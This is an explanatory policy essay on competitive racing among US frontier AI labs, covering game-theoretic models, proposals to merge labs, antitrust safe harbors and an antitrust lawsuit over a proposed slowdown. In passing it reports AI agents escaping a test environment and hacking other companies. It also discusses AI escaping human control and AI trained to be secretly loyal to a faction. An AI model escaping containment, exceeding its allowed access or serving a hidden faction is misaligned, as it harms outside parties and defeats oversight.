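# Reducing racing among US AI companies without merging them

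## Why AI companies race and what could change it

A small group of American companies, known as frontier labs, builds the world's most capable AI models. The main ones are Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. They compete for customers, money and researchers, and many people, including a good number of the labs' own staff, think this competition makes each company less careful than it would otherwise be. One proposed remedy is to merge the labs into a single project. Others would keep them separate but change the terms on which they compete.

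On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay saying that AI development should slow down. Within nine hours, Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed it (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). OpenAI and Google DeepMind nevertheless kept releasing new models. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper companion on November 17 (Riley, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work*, 2026). A day later, Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

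David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, questioned the same night whether the executives meant their call for a slowdown. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for government, and said that if they did not, their call was a bid for rules that would protect them. Both companies have delayed or paused training, which is some evidence against his view. Anthropic put off the pretraining of its next model (the first and longest stage of building one) by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model against theft and improve its alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). OpenAI paused its own training after its agents escaped a test environment in July and hacked at least two other companies, according to remarks by Altman in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety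 slowdown*.

A company can also sincerely want the industry to slow down and still refuse to be the only company that does. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of the AI labs signed an open letter saying that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the text.

### What counts as racing

Racing means developing or releasing AI faster, or with less safety work, than a company would choose if its rivals were not doing the same. Speed alone is not racing, since a lab that expects AI to cure diseases would hurry even without competitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and no change in the terms of competition would remove that reason for haste. Racing is hard to measure because nobody can observe the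 same lab with and without its rivals. Most of the evidence is therefore indirect and comes from insiders' accounts of their own choices, economic models, and the history of other industries.

Rivalry can lead a company to race on speed, which means pushing capability research harder, for instance by giving more of its chips to training the next model and fewer to serving customers. It can also lead a company to race on safety, which means skipping or shortening safety work such as checking a model for dangerous abilities or behavior before customers get it (pre-deployment testing). A company could race on speed alone, running every test anyone asks for while still building the next model as fast as its chips allow.

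A remedy for one kind of racing may therefore not address the other. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed. That gap is central to Gan's criticism in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). The two kinds of racing do affect each other. Required testing delays releases somewhat, and rapid gains in capability leave researchers less time to learn how to make each generation safe. The executives who spoke up in September were asking for pacing, which means slowing the growth of capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up.

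### Seven causes

The company that gets ahead wins customers, revenue and position, partly at its rivals' expense. These gains are the *leadership prize*, and the leading companies are close enough that one release can change who is ahead. On Artificial Analysis' index of coding agents, Gemini 4 Neon scored 59 in November 2026, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 58 but cost roughly twice as much per task.

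A lab ignores the part of the danger from its speed that falls on others. Economists call harm that falls on others an externality, so this problem is called the *hazard externality*. Suppose three labs are equally valuable and a disaster would ruin all of them. A lab that weighs only its own losses counts a third of the industry's losses and none of the public's. It will therefore accept too much danger even if leading brings no prize.

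Skipping safety work saves money, staff time and computing power, even for a company without rivals. Rivalry makes the time saved more valuable. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial", reasoning that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

*Mistrust of what rivals do unseen* is another reason to race. Labs can study each other's products but not each other's internal deployment, meaning a company's use of its own unreleased models, often for AI research. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, had learned to find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in common software for nearly two decades. A lab that suspects a competitor has a similar model has reason to keep racing, whatever the competitor promises. This is why Amodei's September plan starts with outside evaluators who have employee-like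 access to each lab.

Labs pay for chips and data centers long before the resulting models earn the money back, so they need to raise capital, and investors prefer a company that seems to be winning. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) describes the companies as racing for market share and investor cash, and notes that Anthropic was boasting of a $30 trillion market as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Anthropic went public in November. Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. He evidently expected public shareholders to get in the way of that work.

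*Competition for staff* can push labs to race, but it can also push them to act responsibly. A lab that falls behind may lose the researchers it needs to catch up. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that rivals took much more interest in the practice after a few recruits told them so. He calls this a "Race to the Top". His evidence is his own company's hiring, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates praise the practice because they want to fit in. Researchers can also leave over the race itself, as Jacob Coxon did when he quit Anthropic in September 2026, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

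Finally, an agreement binds only the companies that join it, so *rivals outside any arrangement* can take the business the others give up. Such a rival may be American. By Mowshowitz's account, xAI was the one large lab conspicuously missing from the July letter. Rivals may also be Chinese, and Amodei accepts that the American lead over Chinese developers limits how far American companies can slow down.

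### An example with two labs

The situation resembles the prisoner's dilemma, a game theory problem in which each player's best move leaves both worse off. In a simple example, two labs, A and B, are each deciding whether to test a new model before releasing it. The invented numbers below stand for profit.

| | Lab B tests | Lab B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A tests** | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 4, B gets 12 |
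| **Lab A skips** | A gets 12, B gets 4 | A gets 6, B gets 6 |

If Lab B tests, Lab A gets 10 by testing and 12 by skipping. If Lab B skips, Lab A gets 4 by testing and 6 by skipping. Skipping gets Lab A 2 more whatever Lab B does. Lab B's incentives are the same, so both skip and get 6 each, when they could have had 10 each by testing. This happens even if neither lab is reckless or mistaken about the danger. Telling them they would do better if both tested doesn't change the outcome, because they already know it.

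A penalty for skipping changes the result if it exceeds 2. With a penalty of 3, a lab that skips gets 9 if the other lab tests and 3 if the other lab skips, while a lab that tests still gets 10 and 4. Both labs therefore test, and neither pays the penalty. If inspectors catch only half of the labs that skip, the penalty must exceed 4. It must also apply to both labs. If only Lab A faces it, Lab A tests and gets 4 while Lab B skips and gets 12. Gan finds the same pattern in a far more detailed model, where restraint by one lab achieves much less than a common rule.

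The example leaves out a good deal, including that real labs face the same choice again at every release. Suppose each lab expects the other to respond to one skipped test by skipping tests in every later round. A lab that skips then gains 2 today but loses 4 in each later round, getting 6 instead of 10. If it values each round at more than a third of the one before, it does better to keep testing. The expected response deters skipping only if each lab can find out what the other did.

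The original table also leaves out shared danger. Suppose a skipped test by either lab raises the chance of a disaster, with an expected loss of 3 for each lab. If its rival tests, a lab now gets 9 from skipping, less than the 10 from testing. If its rival skips, it gets 1 from testing and 3 from skipping. Each lab therefore does best by matching the other, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other to test, whereas in the original table skipping brought more whatever the rival did. Similarly, for companies that adjust their speed over time, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that racing and restraint are both stable at intermediate levels of shared risk, and that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain.

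The table also leaves out the public, a third company and foreign companies. It covers only racing on safety, so two labs that both test may still rush to build the next model. The gain of 2 from skipping tests is an assumption, and the real gain may be smaller or zero if customers leave a lab whose untested model fails. Much of the disagreement over remedies is about how large this gain is and where it comes from.

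### What experts expect, and the options

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest survey of expert opinion on the danger of racing. In this Delphi study, 272 experts from 37 countries answered the same questions about 24 risks in three rounds between September and November 2025, and saw each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. One risk was "competitive dynamics", meaning a race among AI developers or states that makes the release of unsafe systems more likely. The experts rated its severity at 3.49 out of 5, level with the two other highest-rated risks, dangerous capabilities and the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks. They estimated a 16.6 percent chance that it would cause catastrophic harm by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, if companies and governments carried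 on as before. With pragmatic, cost-effective countermeasures, the estimate fell to about 7 percent, one of the largest drops for any risk on the list.

These are opinions, and the experts may worry more than most, since some volunteered for the study and each rated only risks within their own expertise. When the whole panel chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, competitive dynamics did not make the top five. The definition also covers rivalry between states, so the 16.6 percent is not an estimate for American companies alone. In written comments, one expert expected AI firms to release products they knew to be harmful, as car and chemical makers had done. Another thought the industry could reduce racing with a little coordination, for instance through an insurer that the developers own jointly and use to police one another, but was less sure about rivalry between countries.

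Saeri and colleagues did not ask which countermeasures would work. There are seven main options for competition within the United States. Consolidation would combine the frontier labs into one project run or directed by government, leaving no domestic rival. An antitrust safe harbor, a legal rule on what competitors may agree to without breaking competition law, would let labs like the two in the example promise each other to test. Government could broker voluntary commitments, as the White House did with its accord. Compulsory testing and shared standards would create a common floor, a minimum of safety work that every company must do, so that none gains by skipping it. A common rule on speed would cap the pace of capability research equally for every frontier lab. Liability backed by compulsory insurance would make companies pay for the harm they cause, so they would bear some of the hazard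 externality themselves. The last option is to leave competition alone, on the view that customers already punish unsafe products or that the remedies would mostly protect the leading companies.

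## The case for merging the labs

In the two-lab example, a lab that skips its tests gains 2 and costs its rival 6. An owner of both labs would earn a combined 20 if both test, 16 if only one does and 12 if neither does. The main argument for merging is that this owner would therefore test both models, and nobody would have to enforce a promise or inspect a competitor.

A single owner would also take on part of the hazard externality, since it would bear every lab's losses in a disaster. A private owner would still ignore the harm to everyone else. A government is supposed to consider harm to the public too, which is one reason to put it in charge.

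Another argument for merging is that it would reduce the number of attempts to build a dangerous system. Suppose five labs each build a system that could escape human control, and each attempt has an independent 5 percent chance of causing a global catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 23 percent (1 − 0.95⁵). A single project with the same risk per attempt would have a 5 percent chance, so a merged project could be four times as dangerous as any one lab and still be safer than all five. These numbers are invented, and the argument depends on the labs' risks being independent. If all five labs use similar methods and would make the same mistake, the total risk stays close to 5 percent regardless of the number of labs.

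Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a single project in *IV. The Project* (2024), a chapter of his series *Situational Awareness*. He expects recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work of building better ones, to compress many years of progress into about one. Someone might then have to decide whether to delay the next training run by three months because safety measurements look ambiguous, even as intelligence reports suggest that China has stolen the current model. Aschenbrenner thinks a regulator that takes years to write standards could not make such decisions, and that competing companies might keep racing without pausing. The United States may want to "spend some of our lead" on safety, and a project with one chain of command could do so without first getting separate labs to coordinate.

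He also argues that no private company can keep determined Chinese spies out, and that this alone justifies a government project. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) makes a similar case, saying the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated all the frontier labs. Theft matters to racing because it wipes out the lead that would have given the Americans time to slow down.

### Who would set the pace

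In a state-run project, officials would set the pace, and they might want to go faster than the companies do. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, put AI first among the ten key recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress*. It called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people at every kind of mental work. All 12 commissioners voted for the report. Congress would fund multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and the defense secretary would give the project's supplies the top priority rating for defense orders. The recommendation doesn't require the companies to merge, so they could go on competing, now for government contracts.

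Other supporters of state control care more about who owns the technology. The journalist Spencer Ackerman, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that should not be in the hands of oligarchs. Altman has also entertained state control, saying in about March 2026 that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. A government might not have to take over the companies. As *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out, a project that monopolized the necessary computing power would amount to a ban on frontier training anywhere else.

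Aschenbrenner expects the cloud providers, the labs and the government to form a joint venture, which the Defense Department would deal with much as it deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The labs would merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. The government would set the pace, while the companies would keep a commercial interest in what came afterward. He notes that Boeing built bombers for the military and then used the technology in the 707 airliner. He offers this mainly as a forecast and expects the project to start between late 2026 and 2028. As of December 2026, the labs are still separate, and the White House has settled for an accord on audits.

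Some proposals would share control among several countries. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, describes a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory that many countries run together. Countries and companies would pool their resources in one civilian effort, possibly spread over several sites. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership of companies and allied governments. This partnership would be less secure than a national project but more secure than a company, and several elected governments would have a say in its speed. *CERN for AI*, from the European think tank CFG, proposes a different plan from Brundage's. It would give the European Union its own talent hub and between one and five computing hubs, which would add a developer and leave the American ones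 competing as before.

Companies could also merge without government. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board fired Altman, OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a merger that might have put Amodei in charge of both. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever later testified that Anthropic was at first excited about merging, as Drew reported in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*. The talks soon collapsed over what Sutskever called "practical obstacles". Marketing AI Institute thinks these were probably the two companies' agreements with their investors. The obstacles have presumably grown, since both companies now have far more investors.

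If the merger had gone through, Amodei and the investors would have decided how fast the merged lab moved, and it would still have had to compete with Google and others. A partial merger can speed up development. Google combined its two AI labs, Google Brain and DeepMind. Hassabis credits the combination of Brain's computing power and DeepMind's research culture with a faster pace over the following two to three years, according to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots* (2026). Because Google was chasing OpenAI at the time, its experience is a better guide to what happens when only some labs merge than to what a lab with no rivals would do.

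OpenAI once planned for another form of merging, in which a trailing lab joins the leader. Its 2018 charter commits it to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years, and OpenAI would work out the details case by case. The leader would then set its pace with one fewer competitor. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI cited the clause as part of a structure meant to align its incentives with a good outcome.

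The clause is a weak commitment because OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is safe enough and close enough, and it would have to decide this just when it had the most to lose by giving up. The clause also does not settle what happens when two or three rivals are equally close, which is roughly the situation today. If OpenAI alone stops, the leader still has to compete with the others. *Our principles*, which Altman published in April 2026, leaves the clause out. It says only that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. The charter, including the clause, stayed on OpenAI's website.

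### Rivalry inside the project and abroad

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Hadshar and Davidson, is the most detailed comparison of one project with several. They expect a merger to reduce racing among Western companies, but perhaps by less than its supporters hope, because teams inside a single project would still compete for chips, staff and the director's approval. Supporters can reply that the director sees every team's work and can stop all of them at once. They can add that a losing team gets a new assignment, whereas a losing company may go bankrupt. The strength of this reply depends on the project's design. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open question whether a national project would be one large effort or would contain several distinct ones. If it contained three former labs, each hoping that its model would be chosen,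 much of the racing among them would continue.

Merging would also end the kinds of competition that help safety. Hadshar and Davidson note that rivals have reason to scrutinize each other's systems and to publish safety research in order to look responsible. They also have reason to build safer products, as long as customers want them and can tell which ones are safer.

A national project might also make foreign governments race harder, though the authors see effects in both directions. Pooling American chips could lengthen the lead over China, which would give the US more time to pause later. But China might respond by centralizing its own effort, or try to slow the Americans down, for instance by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could also slow the American project. And if Congress had created the project to beat China,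 its director would find it politically hard to stop at the crucial moment, however long the lead. Aschenbrenner answers that China will probably start a formidable project anyway once it sees what AI can do. If so, American consolidation would do little to increase China's effort. Neither side has much evidence about how the Chinese government would respond.

### Concentrated power and unchecked mistakes

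Hadshar and Davidson worry mainly that a single project would concentrate power. It would have more resources than any one lab has now, and no Western competitor with the skill and motive to expose wrongdoing. It would have less reason to sell its best models, so everyone outside would have to use weaker ones. It would also work more closely with the government than several companies could, since there is only one president to deal with. Together these changes would make it easier for a small group to seize permanent control, perhaps by training the AI to be secretly loyal to them. *AI centralization and the one ring* argues that even a well-meaning project would abruptly take power away from everybody else, and that this would be wrong even if many of them ended up happy with the result.

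Aschenbrenner thinks the danger of a coup is greater if the labs stay private. He argues that a chief executive who controlled superintelligence (AI much smarter than people) could overthrow the government, and he notes that the country does not keep nuclear weapons in check by giving several companies their own arsenals. He would rather trust the courts, Congress and generals who refuse illegal orders, because these checks have held for centuries. Even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project, so Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate confirm the new AI project's key officials.

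This reply works better against unregulated companies than regulated ones. It is also weakened by Aschenbrenner's own point that a chief executive plotting a coup would not need the employees' help, because AI would have replaced most of them. A president in control of the same AI would not need the generals' help either.

Hadshar and Davidson consider ways to limit a single project's power. For example, the project could let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, and the law could bar it from lobbying or buying media companies. But they regard these limits as fragile. Companies today sell access to their models because they would go out of business otherwise, while a single project would do so only as long as the policy lasted.

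It would also be hard for anyone outside a merged project to catch its mistakes. When several labs work on the same problem, one may notice a danger that another has missed, and can say so without its rival's permission. A merged project could hire outside assessors or set up a separate team to attack its own models, but both would depend on the project for access and perhaps for their jobs. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project*, which proposes seven safeguards based on interviews with experts, warns that a careless project could damage national security more than leaving things as they are. Aschenbrenner admits he is not confident that a government project would be competent, but he thinks the alternative is worse.

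### What merging would have to do better

Hadshar and Davidson conclude, very tentatively, that centralizing is "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power. Their conclusion depends heavily on two assumptions. They put the chance of disaster from misaligned AI below 10 percent, lower than many others do, and someone with a much higher figure could reasonably accept more concentrated power in exchange for less racing. They also think it "pretty feasible" to regulate the worst effects of racing among separate companies, and concede that their conclusion could be wrong if it is not. When they wrote, the only binding federal rule aimed specifically at frontier AI was an executive order that made companies share their safety test results with the government, and it was overturned soon afterward.

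They find the security argument less persuasive. A single project has fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them, but it is also a more tempting target, and a very large one has more people and buildings to protect. Government could instead supply strong security to several labs or require it of them, and if that works, preventing theft is not a reason to merge.

The advantage of merging is clearest when danger changes quickly and is hard for outsiders to see. A single owner can inspect all the work and stop it the same day, without drafting a rule or proving to a competitor that it has stopped. If several months' notice is enough and inspectors can see inside the labs, the government can make the same decision without merging the companies. Hadshar and Davidson suggest one such arrangement, in which several companies compete but need a central body's approval before training a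 much more capable model.

Even some of the people most worried about racing want to keep many developers rather than merge them into a single project. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, published a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040. It calls for companies in several countries to advance slowly and disclose "everything but the model weights" (the numbers that make up a trained model), according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, told the 80,000 Hours Podcast that a monopoly or oligopoly on AI would be "terrible" and that other companies should be able to catch up (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). The plan needs a verified deal with China, and Kokotajlo and his co-authors give it or something like it only a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening.

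A merger is also harder to undo than a rule. Congress can amend a bad testing requirement, but it could not easily turn one project back into five companies after they had pooled their chips, researchers and secrets. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* therefore favors a temporary arrangement for a multinational project, with an explicit time limit and permanent terms to follow, though a time limit helps only if those who hold the power obey it.

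A merger would also create a danger before it happened, because companies that expected it would have a new reason to hurry. A lab's share of the joint venture, and its people's place in it, would probably depend on how advanced its models were when the terms were set.

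## The case for letting competitors agree on safety

Labs that stay separate could agree to test their models or to slow down. As in the two-lab example, all of them could gain if they kept the agreement. But American antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors, because such agreements often leave customers paying more or getting less.

Supporters of an antitrust safe harbor think the law discourages agreements that would make everyone safer. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the possibility of an antitrust case can deter labs from working together, even if they would win. Anthropic raised a similar concern in 2024, when it asked regulators for guidance on what safety coordination the law permits.

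### What the law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade", and anyone who sues under it must first prove that there was an agreement. A lab that decides on its own to slow down does not violate section 1, even if it hopes its rivals will follow and they do. Companies risk violating it when they commit themselves to one another, even if they sign nothing.

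A court then judges the agreement in one of two ways. It judges most agreements under the rule of reason, which has three steps. The plaintiff shows that the agreement harms competition, the companies show that it also benefits competition, and the plaintiff can reply that a less harmful agreement could have achieved the same benefits. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, including those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal per se, meaning that they hear no justification for them.

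Customers who prove that an illegal agreement cost them money collect three times their loss (treble damages). If an agreement made AI subscriptions worth $1 less a month to 20 million people for a year, they would lose $240 million and be owed $720 million. They could collect the whole sum from any one of the labs in the agreement, and that lab could not make the others pay a share. State attorneys general can also sue, whatever federal officials decide, and the Justice Department can prosecute the worst agreements as crimes.

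A coordinated pause looks a lot like an agreement to limit output because it is, in form, a deal among competitors to stop developing and releasing products (Felstead, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, 2026). Felstead cites *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), in which the Supreme Court said that courts ordinarily condemn output limits outright. But the Court applied the rule of reason there, because college football cannot exist unless the teams agree on some rules. Labs could ask for the same treatment but would have a harder time getting it, since they already build and sell models without such an agreement.

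Even under the rule of reason, a court might refuse to count safety as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition was good for the country, so the engineers could not defend their agreement by arguing that competition was too dangerous in their profession. A lab defending an agreement to pause would be making nearly the same argument.

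Felstead sees some room for a different result with AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from the labs. But a lab's lawyers have to advise it before any court has ruled, and they may well advise against an agreement that would take years of litigation to defend.

### What labs can already do

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already protects some joint work. Congress passed it for joint research in 1984 and later extended it to joint production and to organizations that write technical standards. Courts must judge the ventures it covers under the rule of reason. Partners who notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of signing owe only actual damages, not triple, if they lose an antitrust suit over the venture.

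Several labs could use the act to set up a joint venture that develops tests for dangerous capabilities, but they could not use it to slow each other down. The act does not cover agreements that restrict a partner's other research, unless the restriction is needed to stop partners from misusing the venture's secrets. It also excludes most agreements about how partners market their own products.

A company that wants advance reassurance can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. The company describes its plan, and the department says whether it currently intends to challenge it. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. Neither reply prevents a customer or a state from suing, and either agency can change its mind later.

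Companies used to have general guidance as well. In 2000 the two agencies published guidelines on collaborations among competitors, which they withdrew in December 2024 without replacing them. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chairman, dissented from the withdrawal. The old guidelines would not have helped much with an industry-wide slowdown anyway. Under them, the agencies ordinarily would not challenge a research collaboration if at least three independent rivals could do comparable research. An agreement among all the leading labs would leave few such rivals outside it. That assurance also never covered agreements that courts condemn outright.

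On February 23, 2026, the agencies asked for public comments on whether to issue new guidance. A former FTC general counsel called the inquiry "timely and welcome" in a comment published by the Mercatus Center. According to Felstead, several other comments asked the agencies to protect safety work among AI labs. Antitrust experts were still calling for guidance on the subject in mid-November, so the agencies had evidently not settled the question.

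### From shared incident reports to agreed delays

How much legal protection labs need depends on what they want to do together. Sharing reports of safety incidents is probably the easiest kind of cooperation to defend. If one lab tells the others how its agents escaped from a test environment, the others can fix the same weakness, and customers lose nothing. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, announced an agreement to share safety information. The legal risk is that a lab describing a problem with an unreleased model may also disclose what that model can do and when it will go on sale, which competitors could use to coordinate their releases.

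Joint testing carries somewhat more risk because it gives labs a closer look at each other's work. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in a 2025 pilot exercise. Labs can reduce the risk by testing models that are already on sale, or by having an outside body run the tests and report only the safety findings.

Common standards are harder to defend legally because they affect companies that had no part in writing them. If the leading labs agreed that no responsible company would release a model without a $50 million testing program, the agreement might make the public safer, but it would also keep out small competitors. The research act's protection for standards covers the organization that writes them, not the companies that take part. A lab faces less legal risk if the organization lets smaller companies and outside experts vote, and if each lab decides for itself whether to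 follow the standard.

An agreed delay is the hardest kind of safety agreement to defend. Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models. Researchers investigate the danger, and work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

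The legal risk of this scheme depends on how firmly the labs commit. If each lab makes its own decision under public pressure, the risk is small, but the labs have little assurance that others will stop too. A formal agreement to pause could be illegal per se. As a compromise, each lab could sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and order the pauses. Felstead considers this more defensible, though one company's failed test would still keep another company's product off the market.

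He points out that labs need commitments, notification, inspections and penalties to make a pause work, and that a plaintiff could use each of these to prove the labs had an agreement.

Incident reports and joint tests make safety work cheaper and better, and they may reduce the mistrust that comes from not knowing what rivals are doing. But they do not stop labs from competing on speed, and the one kind of agreement that would stop them carries the greatest legal risk.

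### Four ways to give permission

Supporters disagree about how much protection labs should get and who should give it. Felstead wants a narrow mechanism with conditions that prevent ordinary collusion, and he opposes a general exemption for AI labs. In a March 2026 Lawfare article, he suggested Congress could add safety work to existing safe harbors, or copy the exemption it gave companies for sharing information about cyberattacks. Agencies could issue guidance without waiting for Congress.

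The options differ most in how they treat private lawsuits.

| Option | What it would do | Could customers still sue? |
|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance or a review letter | Tell labs what federal enforcers regard as lawful | Yes, for triple damages |
| Safe harbor modeled on the research act | Make courts weigh the benefits of listed kinds of safety work | Yes, but only for their actual losses |
| Statutory exemption | Remove listed kinds of safety work from antitrust law | No, if the labs stay within the list |
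| Supervised waiver | Let officials approve a particular agreement and monitor it | No, if Congress has authorized the waiver |

Agency guidance is the quickest option but also the weakest, because it doesn't stop customers from suing. It would reassure a lab that wants to share incident reports, since few customers would sue over them. It would do much less for a lab considering a pause, which might give millions of subscribers a reason to sue. Agencies can also withdraw guidance, as they did in 2024.

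The cyberattack exemption, which Congress passed in 2015, is a good model for an exemption covering AI incident reports. It lets companies share technical signs of an attack and ways to defend against it, but does not let them fix prices, divide up markets or exchange information about future competitive plans. An AI version with the same limits would not protect an agreement about release dates, so protecting a slowdown would require a much broader exemption from Congress.

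A supervised waiver could cover a slowdown with less danger of abuse, because officials would see the terms and could end the arrangement. The Defense Production Act contains such a procedure. Companies that make a voluntary agreement to help with national defense can use it as a defense against antitrust claims if the government approves the agreement and oversees their meetings. It is doubtful that officials could stretch "national defense" to cover a slowdown in AI research, particularly since many of them think national defense requires developing AI quickly.

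Amodei's September essay asked for something in between. He wrote that it would help if the government mediated talks among the labs "or at least" enabled them. To enable them, officials would not have to take part but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Such a waiver would let labs discuss a slowdown, but it might not let them agree to one.

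Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome consistent federal safety requirements but did not need to "wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation" to begin. According to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), he had already promised to match Anthropic's commitment to admit outside evaluators. The two positions are partly compatible, because each lab can admit evaluators on its own, but a joint limit on speed requires an agreement.

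Members of Congress had begun work on an antitrust exemption before the essay appeared. In July 2026, Senators Banks and Schiff backed a bill to exempt labs that share information about threats, according to Mills (*AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). In September, Gold reported that senators had also tried to attach an exemption for AI to the annual defense bill (*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026).

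By October the companies wanted more than a waiver for conversations and had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

### Buist v. Anthropic

On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the SpaceX business that makes the Grok chatbot. In *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, filed in the federal court for the Northern District of California, they allege that the four companies violated section 1 by agreeing to improve their competing products more slowly, which would make subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent a nationwide class of people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. They are asking for treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

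Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs rely on press reports and executives' public statements, with no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They say the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and they treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the other executives' endorsements as acceptance.

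The alleged confirmation came on September 15, when Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. This is probably the plaintiffs' best evidence, because it describes contact among competitors and not just similar opinions. How much it helps them depends largely on what the companies were working on.

The plaintiffs also use the discussion of a waiver against the companies. They say Amodei's request shows he knew the plan might be illegal, and Altman's refusal to wait shows the companies intended to go ahead anyway. This gives executives a reason to keep quiet about legal doubts, because a lab that openly asks for permission creates evidence for people who might sue it.

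The plaintiffs do not claim that the companies are faking their concern about safety. They may not need to, since the engineers in the 1978 case could have been sincere and still lost. Nick Rowley, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, himself says that AI could kill everyone if for-profit companies control safety through private agreements. His clients do not object to the companies lobbying for regulation or for an antitrust exemption. They concede little by this, because the Supreme Court has long held that competitors may petition the government together.

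The plaintiffs' case has several weak points. Four executives can publicly agree that the industry should slow down without promising each other that they will slow down. Altman's most specific commitment on the day of the essay was about outside evaluators, and using them does not in itself limit output. The defendants can also point out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind released new models in November, which is hard to reconcile with a pact to slow down. The plaintiffs could answer that the models would have been better or arrived sooner without a pact.

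To collect damages, the plaintiffs must also show what the companies would have released without the alleged agreement and how much more it would have been worth to subscribers. They sued less than a week after the agreement supposedly began, when there had hardly been time for anyone to lose anything. They have a better chance of getting an injunction, because a threatened loss is enough, but they would still have to prove an agreement.

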